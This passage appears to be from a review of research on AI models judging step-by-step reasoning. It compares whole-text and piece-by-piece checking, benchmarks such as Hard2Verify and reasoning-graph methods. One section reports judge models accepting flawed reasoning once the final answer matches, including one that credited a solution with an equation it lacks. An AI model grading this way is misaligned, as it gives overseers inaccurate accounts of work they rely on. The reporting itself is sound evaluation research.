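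Written solutions don't divide so neatly, so Fang and colleagues had the model check one paragraph at a time with all the earlier paragraphs in view. This version doesn't require knowing which steps depend on which, and it still did better than premise links in most comparisons. On flawed solutions to MATH problems, Qwen2.5-32B identified the first wrong step 33% of the time when it read the whole solution, 54% with premise links and 61% paragraph by paragraph. The premise-link figure comes from that method's developers, so the test conditions may have differed.

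In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with other models, including the stronger DeepSeek-V3.2, and added medical reasoning with planted errors. The first four rows of the table come from Fang and colleagues, and the last three come from Wang and colleagues.

| | False alarms, whole text | False alarms, piece by piece | First wrong step named, whole text | First wrong step named, piece by piece |
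|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, GSM8K | 2% | 1% | 61% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH | 8% | 10% | 45% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, OlympiadBench | 12% | 16% | 34% | 49% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, OlympiadBench | 10% | 35% | 31% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, GSM8K | 21% | 5% | 81% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, medical | 67% | 41% | 45% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | 1% | 18% | 18% | 28% |

The effect of checking in pieces depends on how the judge behaves when it reads the whole text at once. Qwen and Llama missed many errors that way, and checking in pieces generally made them flag more. DeepSeek flagged far too many sound solutions, and checking in pieces made it flag fewer. Part of the effect is therefore a change in how readily the judges flag errors, but some of it is better judgment. For example, Qwen2.5-72B found many more of the errors in MATH solutions with hardly any more false alarms.

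Checking in pieces also lets the judge do more reasoning, since it makes a separate request for each paragraph. In *Hard2Verify*, more reasoning helped even when the layout stayed the same. Gpt-oss-120B's score for labelling steps rose from 61 at its lowest reasoning setting to 75 at its highest. Fang and colleagues compared their method with a single reading of the whole solution, so extra computation may explain some of their gain.

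Another weakness of reading forwards is that a mistake may look fine until a later step exposes it. In the cycling problem, a judge might accept that the average speed is halfway between the two speeds, and object only when the total comes to 4.8 hours for a ride that takes 2 hours out and 3 hours back. Wang and colleagues' own method therefore also checks whether each step properly supports the next. It then shortlists at most five suspect steps and tests whether rewriting each one removes the problem. For Qwen2.5-32B on medical reasoning, this raised localisation from 28% to 40%, but false alarms also rose from 18% to 29%.

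### How good are the strongest judges?

*Hard2Verify* tested 29 judges on solutions by three leading models of 2025 to recent olympiad-level problems, most of them proofs. GPT-5 scored highest at identifying the first wrong step, with 69.7, followed by gpt-oss-120B with 60.6. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which was trained to grade steps, scored only 37.3, compared with 78.3 on the easier ProcessBench. The weakest judges failed because they called nearly every step correct. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, so the best current ones would probably score higher.

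The benchmark also tests structure by having the judge check the same solution in two ways. In one, the researchers asked for the first wrong step. In the other, they asked for a verdict on every step and took the first step the judge rejected as its answer. Asking for every verdict raised GPT-5's score to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8. But it lowered the scores of 11 of the 23 models, including ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, which fell from 45 to 34. The researchers suggest that labeling every step makes a model look more closely, which helps only if the model is capable enough to judge the steps.

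A model that reads each step closely still needs to know the subject to find errors. On *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, models trained to grade steps were worst at detecting knowledge errors.

### Graphs of long traces

Long traces are harder to divide because they repeat steps, reverse conclusions and return to earlier ideas. *LCoT-GV* (Jaulmes and Alam, 2026) cuts each trace at words such as "So" and "Wait". A small language model then checks whether each piece follows from earlier ones or contradicts them. This produces a graph, which a second network, trained on thousands of examples, uses to predict whether the final answer is right.

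Half of the traces ended in a right answer, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Averaging the published scores for traces from two reasoning models gives 76.6% for the graph method, 75.6% for an earlier tree-based method and 69.6% for a classifier that used only the trace's length. The graph method did better than the tree-based method on coding and science, but worse on maths and general knowledge.

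The wording of the steps seems to matter much more than the shape of the graph. When Jaulmes and Alam removed the wording and kept only structural information, such as how many connections each piece had, accuracy fell to about chance on everything except coding. The method also can't show a person which step is faulty, because it predicts only whether the answer is right.

### Right answers reached by bad reasoning

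A model acting as a judge can often solve the problem itself and compare answers, so it may catch wrong answers without checking the reasoning. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, prevented this by using 1,001 maths solutions that reach the original right answer through flawed reasoning. To create the flaws, they deleted a fact from the question, deleted a step, shuffled the steps, or had a model write a circular argument. Judges scored each solution from 0 to 3, and any score below 3 counted as catching the flaw.

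The nine reasoning models they tested solved at least 94.7% of the original problems and caught at least 97.4% of flawed solutions with wrong answers. When the answer was right, GPT-5 caught only 52% of the flawed solutions, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, caught 83%. OpenAI's older o1 caught 25%. (An earlier version of the abstract by Sun and colleagues gave 48% as the low point for frontier models.)

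The researchers also tested 195 people, who solved 81% of the problems they attempted and caught 75% of the flawed solutions that reached the right answer, a gap of only six points. The people had easier problems, all from primary-school maths, while the models also graded competition problems and did worse on those.

People were also more suspicious in general, marking down 17% of sound solutions, while the models marked down between 3% and 10%. These figures give a d′ of about 1.6 for people and between 1.4 and 1.9 for GPT-5. So GPT-5 may be about as good as people at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning, but much more likely to accept either.

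Some of the flaws are debatable too. Models did badly on solutions with a missing step, and people did little better than chance. Even mathematicians disagree about how much an author may leave out. The marking scheme lists "logical leaps" as an error, but no solution in its six examples loses marks for a missing step.

Sun and colleagues think the main cause is that models confirm the answer and then excuse flaws in the steps. The models' own reasoning often fits this description. In one example, a solution about toy cars and trucks appeals to invented principles, including a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra called these principles unnecessary but gave the solution full marks, crediting it with an equation it doesn't contain. That judgment has some basis, because the solution does say in words that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles, but this statement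 only confirms the answer and doesn't derive it.

A more direct test used four openly available models and flawed solutions that each model had accepted. When researchers increased the final answer by one and left the flawed reasoning unchanged, the models reversed their verdicts in 50% to 87% of cases. Altering only the model's internal representation of the answer had a similar effect. The answer therefore strongly influences the verdict. However, the new answer is itself a mistake, so a judge that checked only the last line would also have changed its verdict.

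Models trained to grade individual steps had similar trouble. The best of them caught 68% of the flawed solutions with right answers, but only 49% of those with a missing step. When a step is missing, every remaining line may be correct, so grading the lines separately doesn't expose the gap. Sun and colleagues suggest that training adds to the problem. Many of these models learn from labels that count a step as good if another model can still reach the right answer from it, which a strong model can often do despite a gap.

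These results suggest hiding the final answer from the judge until it has checked the steps. Premise links might also help the judge notice shuffled or missing steps, because it should be easier to spot a step whose premise never appeared. The experiment didn't test premise links, since its judges graded ordinary written solutions.

### When splitting adds errors

Automated fact-checkers split text into small claims because a single claim is easier to check with a search engine than a whole paragraph. The system in *When the Chain Breaks* turns each reasoning step into small factual queries and searches the web for evidence. In its example, a reasoning trace gives the Hubble telescope's launch year as 1992 instead of 1990 and subtracts it from 2025 to find how many years have passed. The subtraction follows from the date given, so only a search can reveal the error.

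Splitting can also cause a judge to flag a true statement as an error. "It was launched that year" can't be checked once a system separates it from the sentence that names the telescope. The Hubble system marks a step as a factual error if its search finds no evidence or conflicting evidence, so it could reject a correct step because of a badly worded query. Its logic checker also flags any small assumption that the trace leaves unstated. Even a good split requires more verdicts, which creates more chances for mistakes, as happened in He and colleagues' study.

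The developers also had GPT-5 give a yes-or-no verdict on each sentence. It caught fewer of the faulty sentences than their system did (66% against 80%), but a larger share of its flags were correct (43% against 31%). The two approaches differ in too many ways to show how much of this comes from splitting. With a different prompt, GPT-5 caught only 4% of the faulty sentences, so the prompt mattered more than the choice between the two approaches.

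### When a model flags steps and a person decides

Flags can lead a person to a mistake that would be tedious to find unaided. In the ReasonDiag study, a mathematics undergraduate used the system on a 97-step calculation and followed the red links back from the final answer to a subtraction where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the flags help people find more errors.

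Suppose a trace has 100 checkable statements, ten of them wrong. At its average rates, the system would flag about 26 statements, including eight of the errors. A person who checks only the flagged statements has about a quarter as much to read, but can't catch the other two errors. If they recognise 80% of the flagged errors, they would catch about 64% of all the errors. That is probably better than most people would manage alone on a long trace. On short solutions, it could easily be worse than checking without flags, since graph readers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment named 85% of the faulty steps that way.

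The person may also trust unflagged steps too much. Jain and colleagues' study found a similar problem, in which the assistant's wrong verdicts misled raters. People and the assistant together did better than the assistant alone when people judged only the sentences the assistant was unsure about and saw its quotations but not its verdicts.

Some flags mark errors that don't affect the answer. ReasonDiag's developers counted mistakes that the model later corrected, such as the one in the first line of the cycling solution. These are worth marking for someone studying how the model reasons, but a person who only wants to know whether the answer is right could waste time on them.

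Flags are least likely to help with missing steps, because a missing step has no line to flag. So the time that flags save is probably best spent looking for what the reasoning leaves out.
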